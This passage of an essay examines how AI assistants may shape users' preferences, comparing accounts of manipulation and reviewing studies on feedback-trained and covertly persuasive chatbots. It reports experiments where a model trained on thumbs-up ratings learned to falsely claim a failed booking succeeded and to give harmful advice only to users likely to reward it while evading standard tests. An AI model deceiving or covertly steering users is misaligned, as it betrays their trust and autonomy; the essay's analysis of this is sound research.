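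The remaining two limits are that the system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape what someone wants, and that it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The second limit is the better argument for comparisons in this example, because a renter who gets comparisons can still come to like answers, but she can't go back afterwards. Kanwal and Tran present all five limits as one possible set and leave it to others to decide how to measure and weigh them. Those decisions would take up most of the work of applying the limits to the renter's case.

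### Whether the system needs a plan

It isn't obvious that most chatbots scheme to change their users. If training rewards each reply separately, it doesn't reinforce giving up two points now to earn more later, so the chatbot in the example would give comparisons.

But a company can select for influence even if the system doesn't plan to influence anyone. Suppose the company builds two assistants, one that always answers and one that always compares, and tries each on a thousand people like the renter. If it looks only at the first rating, the comparing assistant wins by 6 to 4. If it waits for all three ratings, the answering assistant wins by 22 to 18, and the company releases that one. This can happen without either assistant, or anyone at the company, predicting that people's preferences would change.

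Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining can have the same effect. In 2016, YouTube recommended videos partly according to how long it expected each one to keep a person watching in that session. The system chose one video at a time, but its prediction for each video included time spent on later ones. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up making the choices a long-term planner would make. Real platforms don't meet these conditions exactly, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect.

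Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested selection by ratings directly. They had a small, safety-trained model talk to simulated users for only one or two turns. The model's replies varied randomly, and training favoured those that got a thumbs-up. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, for instance, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

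In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect this behavior. When the researchers let trained models write out their reasoning, some of it looked strategic, but most of it was rationalization for whatever training had rewarded.

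These users were other language models, and Williams and colleagues admit that their feedback wasn't representative of real people's. In the test closest to the three-round example, users who followed bad advice enjoyed themselves and then gave higher ratings, which the researchers call an unrealistic set-up. The experiments are good evidence that selection can find an exploitable rating without a plan, but they don't show how exploitable real ratings are. Meta's hearts and OpenAI's withdrawn update suggest that real ratings are exploitable to some degree. The higher approval that Sharma and colleagues found for conversations that risked disempowering users suggests the same. But Meta also found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days.

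There is much less evidence that assistants and their users change together over time. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, a model offers several outputs, users pick one, and the model trains on the picks. Users' tastes then move partway towards the average of what the model now produces. If the model trains only on what users pick, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users come to prefer it. If a different output had started far enough ahead, it would have replaced the others instead. If the developer mixes in enough outside data each round, the system ends up in the same state wherever it starts.

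This is a theory of what would happen if tastes moved that way, and Wei and colleagues tested it on image and text models, not on people. The other half of the loop, in which the model follows the user, is easier to demonstrate. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from ordinary conversations. With simulated users, the retrained model beat its earlier version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and when the users' preferences reversed, its behaviour reversed too. A renter would want this if she had changed her mind for her own reasons, but the method would respond the same way if the assistant had changed it for her.

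Nobody has shown that a deployed assistant makes real people like answers more and then earns higher ratings because of it. The jump from 4 to 9 after a single answer is invented. In the closest study, Agarwal and Sen's participants got Google's AI Mode for every search for two weeks, and at the end they were still less satisfied than people who used Google as usual. They hadn't chosen AI Mode, though, and two weeks may be too short for tastes to change. A company could easily misread its own figures as evidence of this effect, because people who dislike answers tend to stop using the assistant, so the average rating can rise even if nobody's preferences have changed.

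## Coercion, manipulation, persuasion and unintended influence

In the three-round example, the assistant led the renter to prefer ready-made answers and earned higher ratings as a result, though nobody had planned this. Some people would call that manipulation, while others think manipulation requires intent. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses manipulation under malicious uses of AI and covers risks to human autonomy later, under systemic risks. This arrangement fits the second view, because malicious use involves intent.

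### Three questions about any influence

Three questions help tell the main kinds of influence apart. The examples in the last column are things a letting agent might do to the renter.

| Kind of influence | Does it remove or penalize an option? | Does it bypass or distort reasoning? | Does anyone intend it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Yes | No, since giving in may be the rational choice | Yes | Threatens to keep her deposit unless she signs |
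| Deception | No | Yes, through a false belief | Yes | Says a dark flat gets sun all day |
| Manipulation | Not usually | Yes | Yes, on most accounts | Makes her feel guilty for wasting his afternoon |
| Rational persuasion | No | No | Yes | Shows her that the train takes 22 minutes |
| Nudging | No | Sometimes | Yes | Puts energy-efficient flats at the top of the list |
| Unintended influence | Not usually | Sometimes | No | Starts with the nearest flat out of habit, so clients rarely pick distant ones |

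Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define coercion as constraining people's options until their only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. Rational persuasion means offering reasons that people can evaluate. The two are close to moral opposites, but people can see both happening. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to steer people without their noticing.

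The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the table. For example, an agent who sulks whenever the renter turns down a flat slightly penalizes the renter for saying no. Some philosophers count such pressure as manipulation when it is too weak to be coercion.

Nudging is also hard to classify. It means deliberately changing how a choice is presented, without taking any options away, so that people choose differently. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it gives people something to reason about. They think putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works through a bias people don't notice, though it may still be justified.

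Defenders of nudges argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a man on a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the car just as the doors close. Likewise, an assistant recommending flats has to list them in some order, but that doesn't mean landlords may pay to be listed first.

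### What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose three assistants all recommend Mill Lane. The honest assistant names it because it fits the renter's request best, as far as the listings show. The ratings-tuned assistant describes the new kitchen at length because training on thumbs-ups favoured such replies. The landlord-funded assistant names it because the landlord pays the company to steer renters there, and the company does not disclose the payment.

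In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice. In his encyclopedia entry on manipulation, Noggle gives the example of Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

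On this account, the landlord-funded assistant manipulates the renter if the company wants her to think about the kitchen so that she won't ask about the light. The honest assistant doesn't manipulate her even if it gets a fact wrong, because nobody is trying to mislead her. The ratings-tuned assistant also makes her dwell on the kitchen, but Noggle's definition requires an attempt, and nobody at the company was trying to make renters overrate kitchens. Anne Barnhill's similar definition doesn't mention an attempt, so it might cover this assistant.

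A common objection to Noggle's account is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but don't trick anyone. Noggle revised the account in 2025 to address this. He now says that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake.

Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in a person's character, a readiness to influence other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home. An assistant that refused to recommend any flat, even to a renter who badly needed advice, would be closer to this second vice.

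Baron also thinks that people can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, if they want them to do something and are reckless about how they get them to do it. A company that trains its assistant to get thumbs-ups, without checking why users give them, might fit that description. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the vice Baron describes is too broad to define manipulation, because it also covers coercion and people who keep offering rational arguments after being asked to stop.

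Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. The landlord-funded assistant fits this definition as long as the steering stays hidden. The ratings-tuned assistant doesn't, because nobody intends its hidden influence.

Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt, since people usually know when someone is guilt-tripping them. Susser and colleagues would say that the guilt-tripper is probably trying to hide the influence and failing. This reply works for some cases, but a teenager who nags for a phone isn't trying to hide anything.

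All three accounts require a person with a certain aim or attitude. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour that their designers never intended, which is a problem for such accounts. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of work by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues, tries to explain manipulation without requiring intention. Suppose an engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by watch time. The engineer doesn't foresee that the algorithm will show extremist propaganda to everyone, including people who find it repulsive but can't look away.

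Dropping intention from the definition of manipulation would let some unintended influence count, but it would also include cases that aren't manipulation. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who is three months sober. At dinner he sees someone who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. Seeing the stranger's face has influenced him without engaging his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

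So they add that an influence that tends to bypass people's reasoning is manipulative only if that tendency helps explain why the influence occurs. The algorithm meets this condition, since it shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's face would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel, so it isn't manipulative. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes Klenk's related view that an influence can be non-accidental without being intentional if it has the function of affecting people.

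The ratings-tuned assistant can manipulate people on Pepp and colleagues' account. It praises kitchens because praise raised ratings. If praise did so by getting around renters' judgement, the assistant manipulates them. If renters gave more thumbs-ups because they wanted to know about the kitchen, it doesn't. The verdicts come out roughly like this:

| Account | Honest assistant | Ratings-tuned assistant | Landlord-funded assistant |
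|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | No | No, because nobody attempts it | Yes, if the company wants her to overrate the flat |
| Baron | No | Perhaps, if the company was reckless | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues | No | No, because nobody intends it | Yes, if the steering is hidden |
| Pepp and colleagues | No | Yes, if praise won ratings by bypassing judgement | Yes, if its methods bypass judgement |

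Pepp and colleagues' account has the odd implication that two assistants could give the renter the same reply, word for word, and only one would be manipulating her, because only in that one had training favored the reply for its effect on people. She couldn't tell which from the reply itself. To find out, someone would have to look at how the company trained each one.

The honest assistant's "No" also depends on its history. If the company had kept the one-flat format because it raised ratings by changing what renters like, the format would be there because of its influence. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether renters came to like answers for good reasons, such as having their evenings free. "Bypassing reason" is an unreliable test for this because it covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis if read strictly, but includes ordinary behavior such as dressing up for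 a date if read loosely.

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by saying that machines exert "manipulation-like" influence. Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether it is really a problem. The features here are the format of the answer, the aim behind it and whether the user can see that aim, all of which experiments can vary.

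### Book buyers and a chatbot with something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each reader picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

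The researchers also asked readers afterwards whether they had noticed any books being promoted and, if so, which ones. Each reader's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The scores below are averages across readers.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
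| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the chat model to persuade readers affected their choices far more than the chat format did. Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Switching from search to chat raised how often readers chose a sponsored book by 4.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant, though given the margin of error the true effect could be as large as about ten points. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points.

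However, the chatbot showed readers several books at a time, so the experiment didn't test the format that matters most for the honest assistant, which is a single recommendation. A chatbot that named only one book might have had a large effect even without being instructed to persuade.

Readers never saw the instruction, so it could influence them only through what the models wrote. Models' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they attached caveats and warnings to the other books. They rarely made outright false claims. Criticizing the alternatives predicted successful persuasion better than praising the sponsored book did, although the researchers didn't randomize these tactics. Differences in wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap between the chatbots that persuaded freely and those that hid their persuasion.

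If the wording is what influences people, an assistant tuned on ratings that drifted into the same wording would probably influence them about as much as a chatbot instructed to use it. On Susser and colleagues' account, only the instructed chatbot would be manipulating anyone, though the two would look the same to a person choosing a book or a flat.

The labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. This comparison is a bit weaker than the others because the versions with and without labels ran in separate experiments about two weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies a product as sponsored but doesn't help people recognize the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. If the renter saw "Sponsored" next to Mill Lane, she would know that a landlord had paid, but not that the payment was also why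 the chatbot warned her about noise near the flat with the balcony. So an influence can stay hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense even after a company has disclosed the payment.

Readers didn't seem to regret their books much. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not a significant change.

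This is only mildly reassuring about flats. The software picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched each request, so they were probably about as good as the rest, whereas landlords have most reason to pay to promote flats that are hard to let.

A smaller trial suggests that a company wouldn't need to design manipulative tactics itself, because a model given a hidden aim can find its own. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people worked through hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. In scenarios about emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim of steering them towards it, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. Also giving the agent a set of established psychological tactics made no significant difference (41.5%).

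### Eight weeks of covert argument

Changing someone's political views with a chatbot is harder than selling them books, because most people never bring up politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the ordinary version for all eight weeks, and some of these then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

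Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert version shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had less effect partly because it had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It raised the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Among people who did hear its arguments, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, still far smaller than among those who had the open conversation. The covert chatbot's remarks on basic income were short, with a median of 54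 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The researchers measured opinion right after the open conversation, whereas the covert remarks could be weeks old. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, although recent openings weren't randomly assigned.

People who used the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people without being noticed, because people are more likely to notice a chatbot that argues harder or more often.

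The book experiments suggest that conclusion is too reassuring for shopping. The chatbot that hid its persuasion still got 40.7% of readers to pick a sponsored book, and few of them noticed. Those readers had come for a recommendation, so every conversation gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them. Velez and colleagues found something similar in a side experiment. When they paid people to discuss social media, a chatbot that gave a rosy account of it shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and the shift was still 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later. The renter who asks which flat to take is in the same position as the book buyers, because she has raised the subject herself and wants an opinion.

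The open political conversation also shows that influence can be effective without being manipulative. It was by far the strongest influence in the study, and people rated that chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them. Since nothing about it was hidden, Susser and colleagues wouldn't call it manipulation.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies when the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

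"Objective or effect" means that regulators don't have to prove a plan to distort anyone's behaviour if the system does distort it. But "purposefully" might mean that someone at the company must have chosen a technique because it manipulates. Or it might be enough that the technique serves that purpose within the system, which is closer to Pepp and colleagues' view. The ratings-tuned assistant could fall under the ban on the second reading but probably not on the first. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans, but it doesn't bind the courts.

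The landlord-funded assistant has the objective, and describing rival flats unfairly could well count as a manipulative or deceptive technique. But the harm has to be significant. A slightly darker flat probably isn't a significant harm, while a lease the renter can't afford might be. Most everyday steering of shoppers, even when deliberate, seems to fall below that threshold.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and left the ban on manipulation in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

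These additions deal with intention more clearly than the manipulation ban does. They cover systems that a provider intends to generate such material. They also cover systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it, even if the provider didn't intend this, unless the provider has put reasonable safeguards in place.

A similar rule for manipulation would avoid the argument over what "purposefully" means. The developer of the ratings-tuned assistant would have to show that it had looked for flattery and one-sided praise and tried to prevent them. This is a reasonable requirement now that OpenAI has had to withdraw an update for that kind of behaviour. Cardiff University's post similarly concludes that companies should take suitable precautions before releasing such systems, whatever their engineers intended.

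## Can there be harm without coercion or manipulation?

The EU's new rule on sexual images can hold a provider responsible for what its system foreseeably produces, even if nobody at the company wanted it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*, takes a similar view of influence, and argues that social media companies can wrong their users through negligence, without meaning to manipulate anyone. For direct answers, the argument would go like this:

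1. People have an interest in forming their preferences through their own search and reasons.
2. Direct answers predictably reduce or redirect that process.
3. The companies that provide direct answers could do otherwise.
4. Avoidably putting such an interest at risk harms or wrongs people, even if nobody intends it.
5. So these companies can harm or wrong people without coercing or manipulating them.

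The experiments on clicks and on written advice support the claim that answers reduce search, at least for people who get the answer before they have looked around. Companies could fairly clearly design their assistants differently, since an assistant that names one flat could name four. Most of the disagreement is about whether people have this interest, and whether a company does anything wrong by putting it at risk.

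### Why it might matter how a preference forms

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason in the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people exercise their judgement only when they choose, and that someone who just follows custom isn't choosing. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes his claim that our mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". On this view, a renter who goes through a dozen listings finds a flat and also gets a little better at choosing.

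Mill argues that people develop their judgment by making choices. This is a reason to make many choices, but not a reason to make any particular one. A woman who chooses her own job, friends and politics gets plenty of practice, and letting an AI system handle one search for a flat won't weaken her judgment.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test of how a person's desires fit together. Graff explains that philosophers often apply it to autonomy, counting a desire as someone's own if it fits what she wants to want. A smoker fails the test if she craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't. The renter passes if she wants a short commute and is happy to want one.

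The test ignores where a desire came from. This is a problem because the desires a person judges by could themselves come from manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. Graff mentions the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a "deferential wife", who was raised to put her husband's wishes first and does so willingly. The renter in the three-round example would also pass, even though the assistant gave her the taste for answers that she now approves of.

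John Christman added a person's history to the test in 1991. Roughly, a person's desire is her own if she wouldn't have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how it was happening and been able to think clearly about it. Suppose the renter learns that she began to care about new kitchens because assistants that praised kitchens got more thumbs-up ratings. The preference is hers if she doesn't mind, because she cooks more now and enjoys it, but it probably isn't if the discovery makes her want to be rid of it.

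She can't apply this test to a change she can't notice. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, therefore suggest as a basic condition that people must in principle be able to become aware that their values have shifted. They worry that repeated use of AI will produce shifts that people can't detect. One of their examples is an experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and went on making its errors after the researchers took it away. But this experiment only tested how people classify images and included only one later task, so it is far from showing that assistants change what people care about without their noticing.

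The argument needs a stricter test than Christman's. A person who takes a flat because a friend recommended it, and who would happily tell anyone so, has formed her preference in an acceptable way without searching. On Christman's account, people have an interest in not acquiring preferences in ways they would object to, and on Mill's they have an interest in regular practice, but neither account gives them an interest in doing every search themselves.

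### An adviser who always names the right flat

Real assistants make mistakes, so it's hard to tell whether searching matters in itself or only as a guard against those mistakes. To separate the two, suppose the renter has an adviser who always names the flat she would have chosen after a full search. Does she lose anything by taking the advice instead of searching?

When she asked, she put her commute first, which favoured Mill Lane. If she had viewed both flats, she would have come to care more about light and chosen the one with the balcony. So the perfect adviser recommends that flat, and she thinks the adviser is wrong. She can go and see it, but then she is searching after all. Or she can trust the adviser and end up with the flat she would have chosen after viewing both, but without having come to care more about light.

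She may well come to prefer the flat on her first sunny morning there. She still won't know much about other flats in the city, won't have practised choosing, and won't be able to explain her choice except by saying that the adviser recommended it. Someone who hates flat-hunting might think skipping the search was worth it. If the adviser is never wrong and always available, she won't need the knowledge or the practice.

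The adviser's help seems less appealing if it names someone for her to marry. Even if the match is exactly the one she would have made after ten years of dating, many people would feel that something was missing, because part of what they value in a marriage is that two people chose each other. Nothing is missing when the adviser picks her washing-up liquid. So the interest in choosing for oneself seems to be strong for choices that make up a large part of someone's life, and close to zero for most shopping. Choosing a flat is somewhere in between, and exactly where probably depends on the renter.

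The example also assumes that there is a fact about what she would have chosen. If she constructs her preference as she looks, her choice might have depended on the weather at the viewings. The adviser then has no single right answer to give and must decide which of her possible searches to follow. It's hard to call this a great loss of self-government when the weather would otherwise have determined her choice. The loss is more serious if she would have noticed the weather's effect on her and gone back for a second look.

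### Influence as negligence

Graff thinks manipulation is the wrong charge to bring against social media companies, because the standard accounts require an intention and it's hard to say who has one. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything, no single employee may have foreseen the result, and the idea that algorithms have intentions is even more controversial. Graff prefers Pepp and colleagues' attempt to explain manipulation without intention, but points out that their approach requires an explanation of why an algorithm produced a particular output, which is often impossible to get.

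Graff proposes that an influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless other considerations outweigh this. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. Nobody has to prove an injury either. People who expose others to asbestos have wronged them, even if nobody can tell whether the asbestos gave anyone cancer.

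On this account, people are autonomous to the extent that they act for reasons that actually support what they are doing, and that their decisions fit their commitments and plans. Graff's main example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her social media feed shows her posts of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her life, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. A concert is a good way to spend an evening, but a passing mood made her act on a reason that had little to do with her plans. One concert hardly matters, but if this keeps happening, she may give up French and eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who is curious about languages.

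Unlike Alice, the renter asked the assistant about a plan she already had, at a time she chose, so the answer will probably suit her better than an advertisement that caught her in a low mood. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* calls this the "saving grace" of language models.

But she asked for a good flat without saying what "good" meant, so her request doesn't cover the standard the assistant used. She is less likely than Alice to drift from her plans, but more likely to mistake a new kitchen for a strong reason to sign a lease. Asking also increases what the company owes her in one respect. A surveyor she has asked to inspect the flat owes her real care because she will rely on the report, while a stranger on a train who says that Mill Lane is nice owes her almost nothing. Some people also get direct answers without asking for them. A person who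 types keywords into Google and finds a summary above the results is somewhere between Alice and the renter.

Graff accepts that the comparison with asbestos works only if people are generally better able to exercise autonomy without the influence. Graff argues that this is true of social media because feeds can detect and target individual weaknesses in a way that ordinary life doesn't. For direct answers, the alternative is usually a page of links, which has paid listings and can also wear people out. We know that asbestos causes cancer because researchers have followed people who worked with it for decades. Nobody has done anything comparable for direct answers and autonomy, so the weakest part of the argument is its claim that the harm is predictable.

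"Harms or wrongs" also covers several complaints. The renter could end up worse off or less autonomous, or the company could wrong her without either happening.

| What happens | Is she worse off? | Is she less autonomous? | Has the company wronged her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carefully tested assistant recommends Mill Lane, and she finds it too dark | Yes | No | No |
| Years of excellent recommendations leave her unable to choose a flat without help | Not while the recommendations last | Yes | Only if the company could have foreseen and avoided it |
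| A company skips its tests for flattery, but she happens to get good advice | No | No | Yes, on Graff's view |

A company could wrong someone who got good advice, much as a landlord who skips the gas safety check seems to wrong the tenants even if there is no leak.

No landlord can remove every risk, however, so there has to be some limit on how much care people owe. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution would have been less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Nobody can put sensible numbers on a loss of autonomy, but if a precaution is almost no burden, even a small risk makes it negligent not to take it. Some precautions do seem to be that easy. Leung and Urminsky's participants, for instance, found broader answers just as useful as narrow ones. The charge of negligence is therefore much stronger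 against a company that refuses to make an easy change than against one that merely gives direct answers.

### Consent and other objections

An obvious objection is that the renter agreed to all this, since she could have searched and decided not to. In the abstract of a University of Oxford seminar, *Second-order agency*, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on nudges, uses the title's term for this kind of decision. People decide whether to choose as well as what to choose, and for someone who finds choosing an immense burden, handing it over can be a good use of her freedom.

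This reply is convincing when she knows what she is handing over. If she says, "Pick me any decent flat, I'll only be there to sleep," it would be silly to tell her she has lost some of her autonomy. The reply is less convincing about effects that nobody mentioned to her. She agreed to let the assistant find a flat, but she couldn't have agreed to let it teach her to care about kitchens without knowing that might happen.

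Another objection is that people can spend the time they save on choices that matter more to them. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead thought that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking. Buijsman and colleagues accept a version of this. They think it may be harmless for a programmer to get worse at writing code alone if the programmer produces better code with an assistant than before. They worry more about people losing control of their decisions and values. But people can hand over some decisions to make room for others. If the renter spends her free evening working out whether she wants this new job at all, she may have gained more autonomy than she lost.

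Defenders of direct answers can also point out that lists of links were never neutral. Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture Ethical Considerations*, says that even the weather nudges people, so objecting to nudging in general is pointless. If he is right, critics have to show that answers leave people less able to govern themselves than lists do, not just that answers influence people. Nobody has made that comparison.

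People also rely on experts all the time without anyone worrying about their autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues think that AI is different because it gives users so few signs that something has gone wrong. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. A user reading a fluent recommendation often has no similar sign. But most patients couldn't spot a bad scan either, and they rely on the radiologist's training, second opinions and the hospital's reputation. This suggests that the problem is a fixable shortage of such checks on AI, rather than reliance itself.

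The last common objection is that it would be paternalistic to make people search for their own good. Sunstein (2017) argues in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that an institution overrides what someone wants when it insists that she make a choice she would rather not make. An assistant that withheld its recommendation until the renter had viewed six flats would do that, and she would be right to find it infuriating. But the argument from negligence doesn't require this. Sunstein sees considerable appeal in "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default if they prefer. An assistant that asked how much she cared about light, and let her skip the question, would be close to that.

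### Sunstein's case for liberal AI

Sunstein (2026) also makes a positive case for letting AI help people choose in *Liberal AI*. He starts from Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended freedom of choice partly on the grounds that people know more about their own lives than any official does. But people still lack information and have biases. They impose costs on their future selves, which Sunstein calls internalities, and on other people, which economists call externalities.

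He proposes the "Choice Engine", an AI system that helps people overcome these problems while leaving them free to choose. Governments might authorize or even require such systems. The renter's Choice Engine might tell her that people who take flats like Mill Lane tend to underestimate their heating bills, and move better-insulated flats up the list, but she could ignore it. Sunstein thinks people should keep a great deal of freedom even when they are making mistakes, because they care about different things. He thinks personalized help can respect those differences better than one rule for everyone, and that Choice Engines could significantly improve welfare while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity.

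Sunstein doesn't assume that companies or governments will build Choice Engines well. Badly informed or self-interested people might use them to exploit the biases the systems are supposed to correct, and the systems might deceive or manipulate users. He thinks the law has to guard against these risks, and says that illiberal AI already exists.

*Brave New Nudge* directly attacks this proposal, and most of its criticism concerns Choice Engines that work. The Cosmos Institute accuses Sunstein of using only Mill's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know best, which weakens once an AI knows better. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by choosing, and this remains true however much the AI knows. According to the Cosmos Institute, Sunstein partly concedes the point when he writes that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic".

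The essay distinguishes agency, which is being able to get what you want, from autonomy, which is deciding what to want. A woman who takes a Choice Engine's advice on a car may get a better car and so gain agency. If she does the same for every important decision over ten years, she may lose the judgement to know when to ignore the advice, even though she is still free to ignore it.

The evidence for this decline is thin. The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use AI for. It doesn't mention that other students in the experiment used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and did about as well on the exam as the students who had never had AI. Learning mathematics also differs from learning to choose a car. Mill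 may be right that judgement weakens without use, but nobody has shown how much use it needs.

The essay has a better objection to the standard a Choice Engine would apply. Sunstein wants to steer people towards what they would choose if they had good information and no biases, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. If the renter wants a balcony that she will use ten times a year, the Choice Engine has to treat that either as a mistake about her future self or as something she just likes. If she accepts its judgment, her later preferences will partly reflect it, and eventually the system's recommendations will match her preferences because they helped shape them. She would approve of the result, like the renter who learned to prefer answers.

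Sunstein could reply that a good Choice Engine would ask her about the balcony. That would help a lot, but only if she already had a view about the balcony or could form one when asked.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and warns that AI nudging on a very large scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". This seems overblown for a system that people can close or ignore. The more plausible worry behind it is that if one system nudges everyone, people will stop trying different things and learning from the results.

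### A provider who could steer but doesn't

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. He calls being under someone else's arbitrary power "domination", and defines freedom as its absence. An enslaved person with a kind master may be able to do as he likes for years, but he is still unfree because the master could stop him at any time.

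The renter's honest assistant recommends flats that suit her. But the company that runs it could take a landlord's money and change the assistant's instructions, and she couldn't tell from the replies. In the experiment with book buyers, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the assistant had a hidden instruction to persuade them, which suggests how much power the company would have. A renter who depends on the assistant therefore also depends on the company choosing not to use that power.

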